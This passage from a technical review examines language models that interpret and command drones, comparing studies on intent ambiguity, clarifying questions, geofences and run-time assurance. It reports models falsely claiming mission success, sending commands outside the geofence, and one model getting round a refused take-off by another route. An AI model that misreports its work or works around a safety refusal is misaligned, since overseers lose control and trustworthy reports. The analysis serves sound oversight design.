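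A check that uses only the command and the situation can't reliably detect when the command differs from what the operator meant. Suppose two operators say "go back to the tower" in identical situations, one meaning the radio tower and the other the water tower. The model produces the same command for both, so the check gives the same verdict for both, and that verdict is wrong for one of them. A better map or a stronger model doesn't help, because the inputs still don't include which tower the operator meant.

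Checking a command against the original sentence can help catch some errors. "Deliver, then scan" contradicts the instruction, so AeroEval's intent check or a vote among translations like SELP's might detect it. Neither can determine which tower the operator meant, because the sentence fits both. If 70% of operators who say this mean the radio tower, a system that relies on the sentence alone will be wrong at least 30% of the time. The facts missing from GroundAct's instructions are easier to recover, because an agent can discover that a spool is heavy by examining it. To learn what the operator meant, the system needs more evidence about the operator, such as earlier conversation, known habits or an answer to a question.

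### Rewriting the instruction

One proposed remedy is to turn a short instruction into a detailed one before it reaches the vehicle. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, studied a drone-navigation model trained on detailed instructions, such as a right turn and then "proceed straight for 30 meters until reaching the gray rectangular building". People tend to give shorter instructions, such as "Fly toward the building ahead." When 16 people wrote their own instructions for 203 simulated flights, the share of flights that ended within 20 metres of the target fell to 11.3%, from 31.0% with the detailed instructions on the same routes and with the same model.

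Their translator, TGIT, is a vision-language model that receives the short instruction and camera images and writes a detailed instruction. The navigation model stays unchanged. Training has four steps:

1. A language model shortens detailed instructions in a human style. Software collects 100 cases in which the drone succeeds with the detailed version and fails with the short one, so the failure comes from the wording rather than a lack of flying skill.
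2. In each of five rounds, TGIT writes three versions of the instruction for each of 20 cases, and the drone flies them all in simulation.
3. Each flight receives a score, R = 0.5S + 0.3E + 0.2e^(−0.1d). S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, E is the efficiency of the path (0 for a failure), and d is the final distance from the target divided by the length of the correct route.
4. Training makes TGIT more likely to write the higher-scoring versions.

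In practice, the score depends mostly on whether the flight succeeds. A failed flight that ends half a route length from the target scores 0.19, and one that ends a full length away scores 0.18. Training ignores pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from comparing two such failures.

| Instructions | Success in the training scene | Success in new scenes |
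| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, detailed | 31.0% | 11.4% |
| Shortened by a language model | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| Shortened, then rewritten by TGIT | 37.9% | 20.8% |
| Written by people | 11.3% | Not tested |
| Written by people, then rewritten by TGIT | 32.5% | Not tested |

These are large gains, but the headline figure of 37.9% is for machine-shortened instructions. The figure for real human instructions is 32.5%, though the paper's discussion contradicts this by calling TGIT's performance on human instructions "unmeasured". With two other navigation models, TGIT raised success in the training scene only to 10.0% and 7.5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting instructions can't give a model navigation skill it lacks.

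TGIT can't supply intent that the instruction leaves out. During training, the simulator has the correct destination and scores each version of the instruction against it. In a real flight with two buildings ahead, TGIT has to describe one of them without confirmation from the operator. In the new scenes, its versions even did better than the original instructions, which contained more information about the route, so part of the gain probably comes from wording that suits the navigation model rather than from recovering what the person meant.

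A detailed rewrite of a command could make misreadings harder to catch. "The building ahead" may match two objects on the map, so a wrapper would request clarification. Rewritten as "the gray rectangular building with a flat roof," the phrase may match only one, and the wrapper would accept it even if the operator meant the other.

### Asking the operator

*Take That for Me* (2025) describes two earlier methods that let robots ask the user questions. KnowNo asks them during planning. CLARA separates clear commands from ambiguous or impossible ones and asks about the ambiguous ones.

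Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation*, built a drone that asks yes/no questions, but only when the answer would change its plan. If several objects fit the instruction, the system estimates the probability pᵢ that the operator means each one and calculates the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If the operator is equally likely to have meant either of two boxes, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, it is 0.29 bits. When the entropy is high, a language model selects the question expected to reduce it most. With four equally likely boxes, two of them red, asking "Is it a red one?" removes 1 bit, while asking about one particular box removes 0.81 bits on average.

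When the drone can't assess an obstacle, such as smoke that may be toxic, the system plans one route as if the smoke were safe and another as if it were dangerous. It asks the operator only when the two routes differ enough in cost or shape.

In a simulated warehouse fire, a drone that never asked questions succeeded 77% of the time. A drone that asked about every uncertainty and one that asked selectively both succeeded every time, averaging 2.0 and 1.4 questions respectively. In 20 real trials, the drone had to collect medicine from one of several boxes, and asking raised the success rate from 35% to 100%. This is the most direct evidence that questions can correct a misread instruction. However, the test favoured asking, because the instruction didn't identify the box and a drone that couldn't ask had to guess.

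The method works only if the system detects more than one candidate. If the camera detects one box but the operator meant another that is behind a wall, the entropy is zero and the drone does not request clarification.

Letting a language model decide when to ask the operator for clarification is risky because models ask too rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often classify a question as ambiguous when told to, but seldom ask for clarification when given an ambiguous question to answer. Adding retrieved text to the prompt makes them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question is ambiguous. A semantic map in a drone's prompt might have the same effect, though the paper didn't test this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites findings that ten models had a bias against asking that grew as conversations got longer, and that models using software tools tended to invent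 missing values instead of requesting them. Ordinary code should therefore trigger a clarifying question whenever a lookup returns two objects or a required field is empty.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied people who were following instructions to build with blocks. It found no strong link between ambiguous wording and their questions, which were mostly about details they needed for the task, such as a block's position, orientation or colour. By the same logic, a drone told to "check the area" should ask what to look for, not simply because the words are vague, but because the right height and camera depend on the answer.

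### Showing the interpretation before take-off

Clarifying questions cover only the uncertainties that the system detects. An operator who sees the interpreted task may notice an error that the system did not detect.

In *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, De Cubber and Doroftei (2026) propose a design for single drones and small swarms. It turns a short command, such as "observe the area north of the building", into a task type, a place and any stated constraints. It accepts only predefined task types and avoids assuming anything the operator hasn't stated. Before the flight, the operator can inspect this interpretation and a summary of the planned actions. The proposal is sensible but conceptual, and the paper reports no user tests.

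*SAUCF* (Shah, Aggarwal and Saraswat, 2025), a system for farm drones, has been used in real flights. It first confirms the operator's identity by voice and face recognition, then transcribes the spoken command. GPT-4 classifies the command as safe or unsafe, extracts the mission's parameters and prompts the operator for details such as the field boundary and the altitude. Fields over 4 hectares trigger a warning and a request for confirmation. The operator then sees the flight path on a satellite image and can change it, reject it or authorise take-off. During the flight, the operator can take over by remote control.

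The extra prompt for large fields would catch a farmer's file that covers the whole farm instead of one field, but if the file covered the wrong 3-hectare field, the operator would have to notice the mistake on the map.

Shah and colleagues report that planning took 72.8 seconds on average and that the safety classifier classified 39 of 40 commands correctly, but they didn't measure how often the system misread a command or how often operators noticed. According to the abstract, SAUCF leads to fewer command errors than waypoint-based tools, but the results don't include this comparison. The identity checks don't prevent misreadings, because the system can misunderstand an authorised farmer as easily as it can misunderstand anyone else.

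*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how operator approval affected mission success. Ten drone operators, from novices to experts, each used four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. In one method, the operator saw a plain summary of the plan and could inspect the model's reasoning and the code. If the operator rejected the plan and gave a reason, the model wrote another. This method succeeded in 94% of missions, compared with 62% when the same system carried out its first plan without approval.

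That is strong evidence that human review helps, but not that it catches misreadings. Every trial had the same mission, so there was little to misread. The failures without approval came from wind zones (19% of trials), a badly placed relay drone (12%) and path-finding errors (7%). Operators could also add information the model lacked, such as a weather alert.

The content of the display probably matters as much as having one. A map makes it obvious that the wrong tower is selected, but it doesn't show that a condition is missing. The summary for the school roof could include the line "Conditions: none", which might remind the operator about the children.

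### The human-swarm study

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates drones and ground robots during emergencies at a chemical plant. It reports that the system reduced operator interventions by 77% and "physiological stress" by 49%. Experts wrote its rules beforehand in linear temporal logic, including one that puts rescuing people before other tasks. When the robots find a fire or a casualty, software works out which task sequences the rules allow. A language model retrieves the most relevant emergency procedure and drafts possible sequences of steps, and an optimiser assigns the steps to robots. Operators can correct what the cameras have identified, discuss the plan with the model, drag tasks from one robot to another, draw search areas and control a robot directly.

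Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant expertise, received training and then completed three simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty. The researchers compared fully manual planning with planning that used the system, recording heart rate and skin response throughout. After each trial, the volunteers filled in questionnaires on workload and usability.

| Measure | Manual planning | With the system |
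| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of interactions | 3.49 | 0.79 (77% lower) |
| Planning time, non-experts | 101 s | 48 s |
| Plan quality score | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Workload, from questionnaires | – | 49% lower |
| Stress, from heart rate and skin response | – | About 11% lower |

The abstract attaches the 49% to the wrong measure. In the results, 49% is the reduction in how demanding the volunteers said the work was, and the physical measurements indicate a much smaller reduction. Both reductions are relative to planning everything by hand, so they mostly show that people work less when software does the planning.

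Neither figure measures misunderstanding. Operators may intervene less because the system makes fewer mistakes or because they notice fewer of them. The study weakly supports the second explanation. Non-experts intervened 0.3 times on average and experts 1.1 times, and the experts ended up with better plans (9.8 compared with 9.0). Chen and colleagues attribute the non-experts' low figure to their unfamiliarity with the domain, which suggests that they intervened less partly because they didn't know what to correct.

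A separate test without human verification is more informative. Plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. The human checks evidently corrected many errors, but the paper's examples are mainly errors of perception or planning. In one, the system mistook a bottle of disinfectant for a fire extinguisher, and in another it classified toxic green smoke as a useful resource. To measure misread intent, the researchers would have had to give each volunteer a goal and count how often the plan served a different one.

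The system also needs a lot of attention from its operators. In an 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, one operator performed 140 operations, or one every 4.7 seconds on average. In tests with eight real robots in a model plant, three operators together intervened about 50 times per trial.

### What asking costs

Drone research has measured how long approval takes. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, missions lasted 463 seconds on average with the operator's approval and 387 without it. Approval probably adds less time than this 76-second difference, because failed missions stopped early and more missions failed without approval. The added time is worthwhile for a search that would otherwise fail 38% of the time. The effect on workload is unclear, because the table of results gives self-rated workload as 28.3 out of 100 with approval and 42.8 without, but the text describes a small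 increase in burden with approval.

A rough rule is to ask when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the current interpretation is wrong, L is the time that a wrong mission would waste and c is the time it takes to get an answer. In the earlier bridge example, flying to the footbridge by mistake would waste about 660 seconds, and the operator might answer in 20. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 20/660, or about 3%. Jev-AD's thresholds for asking, by contrast, don't depend on what a delay would cost.

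Urgency makes both a delay and a wasted flight more harmful, so it is a weaker reason not to ask the operator than it seems. It is a much stronger reason when the delay alone would ruin the mission, as with a bridge inspection that has only 16 seconds to spare. Even then, the drone may be able to ask on the way. If both bridges the operator might mean are upriver, the drone can take off at once and needs the answer only when it reaches the point where the routes separate. The method that Fang and colleagues use to compare routes could find that point.

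Frequent requests may also lead people to approve plans without reading them. No study found so far has measured this in drone or vehicle control. The closest evidence is *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied everyday decisions such as planning a trip or choosing a smart lock. Half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions before an assistant gave its recommendation, and the other half received it directly. Each person saw one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as installation within a week.

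People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error when it concerned the same part of the decision as a question they had answered. Similarly, a drone operator who has just answered "the road bridge" might overlook that the plan covers only one side of it.

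Drone pilots may be more careful, since they could lose an aircraft and the participants risked nothing. But even without the questions, people can read a plan and miss what is wrong with it. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, only six of 21 people identified a recommendation that broke a requirement, and only one identified a factual error.

A confirmation screen could make it easier to compare the plan with the operator's request by showing each requirement, in the operator's own words, beside the part of the plan that meets it. This could help especially when the operator has already been asked a question on the same subject. Researchers could test this cheaply in a flight simulator by giving operators a goal, altering some of the plans so that they no longer meet it, and counting how many of the altered plans operators approve with and without being asked questions first.

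## Which decisions to keep outside the model

The decision about whether a drone carried out its approved plan is best kept outside the model. Asking the model is the easiest way for an operator to find out, but its answer can be wrong. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) compared the model's answers with the flight records of 1,037 trials. The drone failed its mission in 124 trials, and the model reported success in 62 of those.

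A mission requires many judgements, such as what the operator wants, how long to hover, whether to cross a boundary and whether the job is finished. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another, so it makes sense to decide for each judgement whether the model, ordinary code or a person should make it.

### A common interface with 98 tools

Ramos Silva and Burke tested DroneServer, a system that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software. A tool's provider describes its functions once, in machine-readable form, and any compatible application can then offer them to its model. Connecting ten models to five kinds of drone takes about 15 separate pieces of work with a common standard, but could take 50 without one.

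DroneServer offers 98 tools for commands, missions, safety functions and telemetry (the drone's own record of its position and condition). It translates tool calls into MAVLink messages, so the same tools work with ArduPilot and PX4. A program called the harness sends the model the operator's request and the tool descriptions. The model calls a tool, such as one that flies the drone to a point, and the server either passes the command to the drone or rejects it. The harness returns the result to the model, which calls the next tool, and this repeats until the model reports that the mission is finished. Between turns the model keeps only the conversation text, so it has no information about the drone's position unless it calls a tool to get it.

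The server treats every command as untrusted and runs the same checks in the same order. It first checks the client's identity and permissions, the drone's state, how dangerous the command is, how often such commands have arrived, and whether a destructive command has been confirmed. It then checks the altitude, speed and coordinates against fixed limits, checks the target against the server's own geofence, and checks the command's preconditions. If the checks hit an internal error, the server blocks the command. When it refuses a command, it returns the rule the command broke and a suggested fix.

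Some commands are safer to allow than to block. If the telemetry is out of date, the server blocks commands that start movement but still lets the drone land or return. This avoids the problem with "eventually" rules, where a monitor could stop a drone from landing because its task was incomplete.

### Ten missions, scored from flight records

Each mission was a paragraph of plain English, without worked examples.

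| Mission | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Take off to 20 metres, hold for about ten seconds and land |
| 2 | Fly 60 metres north and land |
| 3 | Fly a square with 60-metre sides |
| 4 | Upload a mission plan and fly it |
| 5 | Fly out and return to the launch point |
| 6 | Find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return |
| 7 | Read and change an autopilot setting |
| 8 | Fly to a point 50 km away, outside the geofence |
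| 9 | Respond to a misleading instruction that calls for dangerous actions |
| 10 | Start, supervise and finish a survey with 16 waypoints |

Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI flew eight of the missions in simulation, five times each on both autopilots. One model counts twice because it flew with and without its reasoning mode. Missions 6 and 10 were separate campaigns. Each trial was scored as a pass or fail using data from a telemetry recorder, the server's log and a copy of the MAVLink traffic, none of which the model could alter. The researchers recorded the model's closing report separately.

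On the six routine missions (1 to 5 and 7), the eleven models passed between 76% and 100% of their trials on ArduPilot and between 60% and 100% on PX4. Eight passed at least 90% on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. Take-offs and simple movements almost always worked. The better models outperformed the rest mainly at uploading a plan and returning from a distance.

Three much smaller models, which had up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and ran on a laptop, did badly. Two passed only the take-off and out-of-zone missions out of eight, and the third passed only one. In the out-of-zone mission, the server refused their commands, so passing it is weak evidence of the models' ability.

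One possible explanation for the failures was that 98 tool descriptions, about 23,000 tokens, were too much for the small models to handle. Ramos Silva and Burke tested three small models with all the tools, with a fixed set of 25, and with a search function that loaded descriptions only when needed, running 15 trials per model in each condition. Gemma 4 E4B passed two trials with all the tools, eight with the fixed set and five with the search function. Qwen 2.5 7B passed four, two and four respectively, and Llama 3.1 8B failed every trial. Loading fewer descriptions helped only Gemma, and most failures came from the models' own errors.

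The scores for the larger models are somewhat generous. After flying trials, the researchers made six changes that made passing easier, such as allowing a more lenient arrival distance and repairing their own server. They also replaced a result with a repeat flight's only if the original had failed or been cut off, so repeats could raise the pass rates but not lower them. A second attempt can succeed by luck. When they repeated 17 PX4 trials that had passed, without scoring the repeats, only 14 passed again. They disclose these changes in detail. A stricter count of the trials that their own limits stopped would reduce the number of models above 90% on PX4 from seven to six, or to five on the strictest count.

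The real flights add little to the evidence from simulation. Of 27 scored flights, 25 passed. All 27 took place inside netted cages, with a 3-metre ceiling, a speed limit of 2 metres per second and a safety pilot holding a switch that cuts the motors. In a demonstration, five models each had to choose a random compass direction and fly one metre that way on two different drones. All ten combinations succeeded, but only after 20 attempts in total. The researchers also wrote and ran every test themselves.

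### A boundary enforced by code

The out-of-zone mission is the clearest case for keeping a decision outside the model. In 110 trials, the models declined 48 times and sent the command 62 times. The server rejected all 62 commands, and no drone left the permitted zone.

The geofence mattered. MAVLinkMCP, the open-source project from which DroneServer grew, has no geofence, and the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials when it flew the same mission with that server. These models declined to send the command less than half the time, so their willingness to decline shouldn't be relied on as a boundary. Sending the command isn't necessarily a serious misjudgement, though, if the model can rely on the server to refuse it.

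The checks add almost no delay, with a median of 0.12 milliseconds, but they have gaps. The fence has no vertical dimension, although a separate limit covers altitude, and it doesn't apply to commands that another program sends without going through the server. Except in missions it manages itself, the server checks the target before the flight and doesn't continuously monitor the drone. If wind pushes the drone over the line, the autopilot's own geofence has to respond.

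Testing also revealed errors in the safety code. One was a ceiling check that could have hidden a geofence breach. The researchers fixed it, but the error shows why someone other than the developers should test such code.

A confirmation step that ran through the model did not restrain it when it was misled, so a person needs to approve dangerous commands through a channel the model can't use.

### Ten seconds without a clock

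Mission 1 required the drone to hold its position for about ten seconds. All 110 trials passed on altitude and landing, but the drone held its position for between 8 and 12 seconds in only 26 of them, and left before 8 seconds in 53. The median hold was 8.3 seconds, and the range was 1.1 to 26.7 seconds.

This failure has more to do with timing than with understanding the request. DroneServer gave the models no way to wait except by calling another tool, and the median turn took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. A model that takes 3.1 seconds per turn can hold for 9.3 seconds by checking the drone's status three times, but a fourth check extends the hold to 12.4 seconds. A model that takes 0.6 seconds would need 14 to 20 checks. Turn times also vary, so neither model can predict exactly how long its next check will take.

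If the hold were scored, only one model on ArduPilot and three on PX4 would pass 90% of the routine missions, instead of eight and seven. Each model flew about 30 routine trials on each autopilot, and five of those were this mission, so a model that missed four of its five holds couldn't reach 90% even if it passed every other trial.

Ramos Silva and Burke suggest timestamping every telemetry reply and adding a tool that waits for a set time. A MAVLink waypoint can also include a hold time, like the ten seconds in the bridge example. On aircraft that support this, the autopilot counts the time, but the model still chooses how long to hold.

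Deadlines also need to be enforced outside the model. A model can turn "be back before the rain" into a latest landing time of 15:20, but a program with a clock has to send the drone home, because a model's turn has no maximum length. Emergency stops are even less suited to a model. A stop through DroneServer's model takes at least one turn, and a drone flying at 12 metres per second covers 37 metres in a 3.1-second turn. The researchers call stopping through the model the weakest stop in their system and don't rely on it.

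### Whether the drone has arrived

Ramos Silva and Burke read the transcripts of all 62 failed trials that a model had reported as successes. In 28 of them, they could trace the mistake to a message from their own server. Five of those messages were false. The other 23 were true but easy to misread, and most came from movement tools, which returned "success" once the drone had accepted the command. The model took this to mean that the drone had arrived.

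If a drone has to fly 60 metres north and then 60 metres east, and the model sends the second command as soon as the first returns "success", the drone turns east near the start and never reaches the first corner. Errors of this kind were the largest group of failures, accounting for 20 trials. A message such as "command accepted, 60 metres to go" would be much harder to misread. Better still, the tool could wait until telemetry shows the drone has arrived, as some tools in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* do.

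In the other 34 trials, nothing from the server supported the report. One model's message described the mission as complete and gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

A report of success is still some evidence. Overall, 12% of the trials failed. The models reported success 975 times, but only 913 trials passed, so at least 62 of those reports, or about 6%, were false. An operator who only wanted a nice view of the river could accept that risk, but an operator who has to certify that a bridge is safe could not.

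The models did much better when the server made a problem explicit. In 27 routine trials, the server refused at least one command for breaking a rule, and 22 of those trials still passed. Models can evidently act on a clear refusal, but an ambiguous success response misleads them.

Code can also be wrong about a mission's status. In 13 failed PX4 trials, the server accepted a mission plan and reported that the mission had started, but the drone didn't fly it. The model's plan was correct in 11 of these trials. Status should therefore be based on measurements of what the drone has done, such as reaching each waypoint, rather than on the commands the software has sent. A drone can still reach all six positions at the bridge and return with blurred pictures, so a person or a model that can examine the pictures should judge them.

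The software that tracks a mission's progress can also keep it going without a model. In one test, a script started a long survey and then lost its connection for four minutes. The server held the plan, and the drone completed all 19 items in a 37.8-minute flight. When models supervised Mission 10, a different survey, three of nine scored trials passed. Only one had passed before the researchers raised the limits on turns and cost.

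### What a model adds to a fixed script

A script with no language model passed all eight missions it flew on ArduPilot and, after repairs to the server, all 40 of its runs on PX4. It was faster than the models and its timing was exact. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a script is the better controller for any task known in advance, which includes most of their missions.

This comparison weighs against using a model for routine flights. A company that inspects the same bridge every month gains nothing from having a model work out the route again. It could use a model to help write the script once, then test the script thoroughly and reuse it.

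The hospital mission is a better test of what a model contributes, because the instruction doesn't include the destination. The model has to query a map service, choose the nearest hospital, pass its coordinates to the drone tools and bring the drone back. In the first scored round, 27 trials failed. After the researchers fixed three defects in their server, 14 failed and the models passed 37 of 51 (73%).

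A programmer who expected this request could also write a script for it, but with the model, nobody has to anticipate the request. The next operator might ask for the nearest open pharmacy or a hospital on this side of the river, and each would need another script. The model is most useful for choosing the destination. Ordinary code could then handle the flight, the timing and the return.

Models can also work around a refused command. On one real drone, the motors were already armed and the take-off command was refused, so the model read the flight mode and made the drone climb with a relative movement command instead. This rescued the mission, but it would have been dangerous if the refusal had been meant to keep the drone on the ground. A wrapper therefore has to check for an effect, such as the drone leaving the ground, in every tool that could cause it.

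The study did not test ambiguous instructions or changes of plan in flight, where a model's advantage over a script should be greatest.

### Trials with several drones

Experiments with swarms, in which one model must track several aircraft, also support giving the model specialised tools. *Autonomous Control of Drone Swarms Using AI Agents*, Iannoli's University of Bologna thesis, describes the research that led to *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*. The system connects models to drones and sensors through an MCP gateway. Six models attempted four missions in simulation: covering an area with a dedicated planning tool, covering it without one, flying in formation and irrigating fields.

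The models reasoned well but had trouble reliably carrying out even fairly simple missions without extra support. Planning tools and run-time safeguards made them much more robust. Higher token use was not associated with better or more reliable execution. This fits with DroneServer's results. Dividing a field among drones is a geometry problem, and a model that writes more text about it can still get it wrong. However, Iannoli derived some of the safeguards from failures during development, so those safeguards may work less well on other kinds of missions.

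In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan of Stottler Henke report flying real aircraft outside a cage. In their system, one GPT-4o agent supervises the mission and three others each manage a drone. The drones take off vertically and then fly like aeroplanes. An outside team observed four flights, each with three drones and three safety pilots.

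| Flight | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The drones flew their routes, but one did not return by itself and needed a manual override |
| 2 | The supervising agent declined to take control from the pilots |
| 3 | The same failure, despite changes to the code |
| 4 | Complete success, including a change of plan in flight |

The researchers count flights 1 and 4 as successful, with one exception in flight 1. Only flight 4 meets their own definition of success, which requires every drone to return without a pilot's help.

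The failed handovers show why leaving a safety check to a model is difficult. The supervising agent reported that the safety conditions were unmet, and the researchers suspected a discrepancy in the reported altitude. Changing the code did not help, but flight 4 worked after they refined the safety instructions in the prompt. If ordinary code had made the decision, it could have logged which condition failed and by how much. Declining the handover was at least the safer error, since a pilot was already flying each drone. In simulation the drones had taken off by themselves, so no pilot had handed over control at altitude.

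In flight 1, a drone was set to return only after reaching its final waypoint, but wind caused it to miss that waypoint. The rule was too rigid, and a second trigger, such as a time limit or a low battery, would probably have brought the drone home.

Flight 4 is the best evidence in favour of the model. The operator unexpectedly asked for one drone to return early and for another to take over its waypoints, and the agents did this correctly. Operators can conveniently make such requests in a few words, as in the paper's example "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue". The model converts this instruction into two function calls, which software can check before any drone moves. One success doesn't show how often this would work, but a fixed script would not have covered this kind of request.

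### How aviation rules treat an unproven component

Run-time assurance is an aviation method for using components that engineers can't prove safe. A simple monitor checks the component during operation and overrides it if it is about to cross a safe limit. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out an architecture for this. It covers functions, including off-the-shelf ones, whose developers did not follow traditional aerospace standards. ASTM describes the method as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers show that a function is safe before anyone uses it.

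Engineers must prove that the monitor is safe, rather than the language model. ASTM requires the run-time assurance components to meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets for them. Meeting that level is much easier than proving a language model safe, because a geofence check is a short calculation that engineers can specify and test exhaustively. RoboGuard similarly separates the monitor from the planner, though a language model writes the rules that its monitor enforces.

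DroneServer follows this pattern but falls short of the F3269 standard in two ways. Its developers did not build the monitor to a formal assurance level, and when the monitor intervenes, it mostly refuses the command instead of handing control to a recovery function. Refusal is enough for a hovering drone because it stays in place. An aircraft that must keep moving would continue towards the boundary, so its monitor must be able to turn it round.

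The monitor must also act early enough. Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 12 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and has a monitor that checks its position every 2 seconds. In the worst case, it crosses the monitor's limit just after a check and needs

12 × 2 + 12² / (2 × 4) = 24 + 18 = 42 metres

to stop. The monitor's limit should therefore be at least 42 metres inside the real boundary. Checking ten times a second would reduce this to about 19 metres.

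In June, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), released a draft of its latest guidance on AI and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends earlier guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the draft treats a large general-purpose language model as an off-the-shelf component because the user has no control over how the developer designed it. Such a model may be used only up to assurance level D, the lowest with any requirements, and may not contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation.

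If that position is kept, a language model could suggest a route, but the argument that the flight is safe couldn't depend on the route being good. Another system would have to keep the aircraft from colliding with something or straying over a crowd. For operations with little human involvement, the draft describes an oversight system that is independent of the AI, can constrain or override it, and alerts the operator. DroneServer constrains the model but doesn't alert anyone.

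None of this is binding yet. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September EASA still had to respond to comments on its first proposed AI rules, and that a second proposal will apply those rules to individual areas of aviation. The first industry standard for assuring AI in aircraft was still a draft in November 2026. Ramos Silva and Burke note that it covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service.

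European operators can assess a drone flight in the "specific" category with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes SORA as a way to determine what evidence and assurance an operation needs, in proportion to its risk. The same drone and model could therefore need much less evidence for a flight over an empty field than for one over a city.

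The geofence also matters for SORA. Earlier EASA guidance includes verifying the system that keeps a drone inside its approved volume, and requires EASA to do this itself at the highest levels of assurance. DroneServer's geofence would probably not be enough by itself, because other programs can bypass it. Ramos Silva and Burke say they need an assessment of this kind before they fly outside a cage.

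### Whether stronger models should decide more

The case for giving models more responsibility is that fixed rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, while models keep getting better at handling others. Ramos Silva and Burke describe a future in which a model does more of the sensing, planning and acting, and they want the safety layer to limit the model's commands but not its reasoning. Pilots tend to be more cautious. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents them, as saying that human operators "must remain the sole decision-making authority".

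The flights support giving strong models more of the planning. The best models passed every routine trial if the hold is left out of the scoring, while the laptop models failed most of them. In the AeroGen experiments, the strongest models wrote a working program every time they had a full description of the site. Ramos Silva and Burke tested models including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.20, and newer ones would probably do better.

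A stronger model alone wouldn't solve the timing problem, because the obstacle was the missing clock. It would be quicker to use a wait function if it had one, but then code would be doing the timing. For false reports, a stronger model should make fewer of the 34 unsupported claims and might question an ambiguous "success", but it can't detect a false message from the server unless it has another source of information.

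The case for keeping boundary checks outside the model doesn't depend on how good the model is. If a future model declined 99.9% of out-of-zone requests, a fleet that received 10,000 of them would still have about ten drones heading out of the zone. A check that takes a fraction of a millisecond would stop them. A stronger model might also be better at finding another way to reach a goal after a refusal, as the model with the armed drone did, which makes it more important that the checks cover every way of reaching it.

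Requiring a person to make every decision also causes problems. People approve plans with errors in them, and EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. People also react too slowly for some decisions, and others come up too often for them to handle. It is better to save their attention for deciding what they want and which risks they accept.

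For the bridge inspection, the evidence suggests a division like this:

| Decision | Who or what should make it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which views would show cracks under the deck | Model, with the operator's approval | Requests vary too much for a fixed rule |
| Which of two north bridges to inspect | Operator | Only the operator knows |
| How long to hover at each position | Model or operator chooses; code counts | The model has no clock |
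| Whether the battery is sufficient | Code | It is arithmetic |
| When to turn back | Code, from the approved deadline | A model's answer may come too late |
| Whether the drone reached each position | Code, from telemetry | The model's report may be false |
| Whether the pictures are good enough | Model, then operator | Telemetry doesn't show what is in a picture |
| Whether to move the geofence | Operator, within the flight's permission | It changes the risk to other people |

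Fixed rules are weakest in the case in the last row. Suppose a motor begins to fail and the only empty field within reach is 20 metres outside the geofence, while the ground inside it is full of people. A rigid fence would keep the drone above the people, and a capable model might well identify the field as safer. But a model that could override the fence in an emergency could also override it because it had misclassified a shadow as a crowd. Engineers can avoid much of this conflict by marking emergency landing sites before take-off, including some outside the normal zone, and letting the autopilot use them when a motor fails. The model could help to find those sites early enough for a person to check them.
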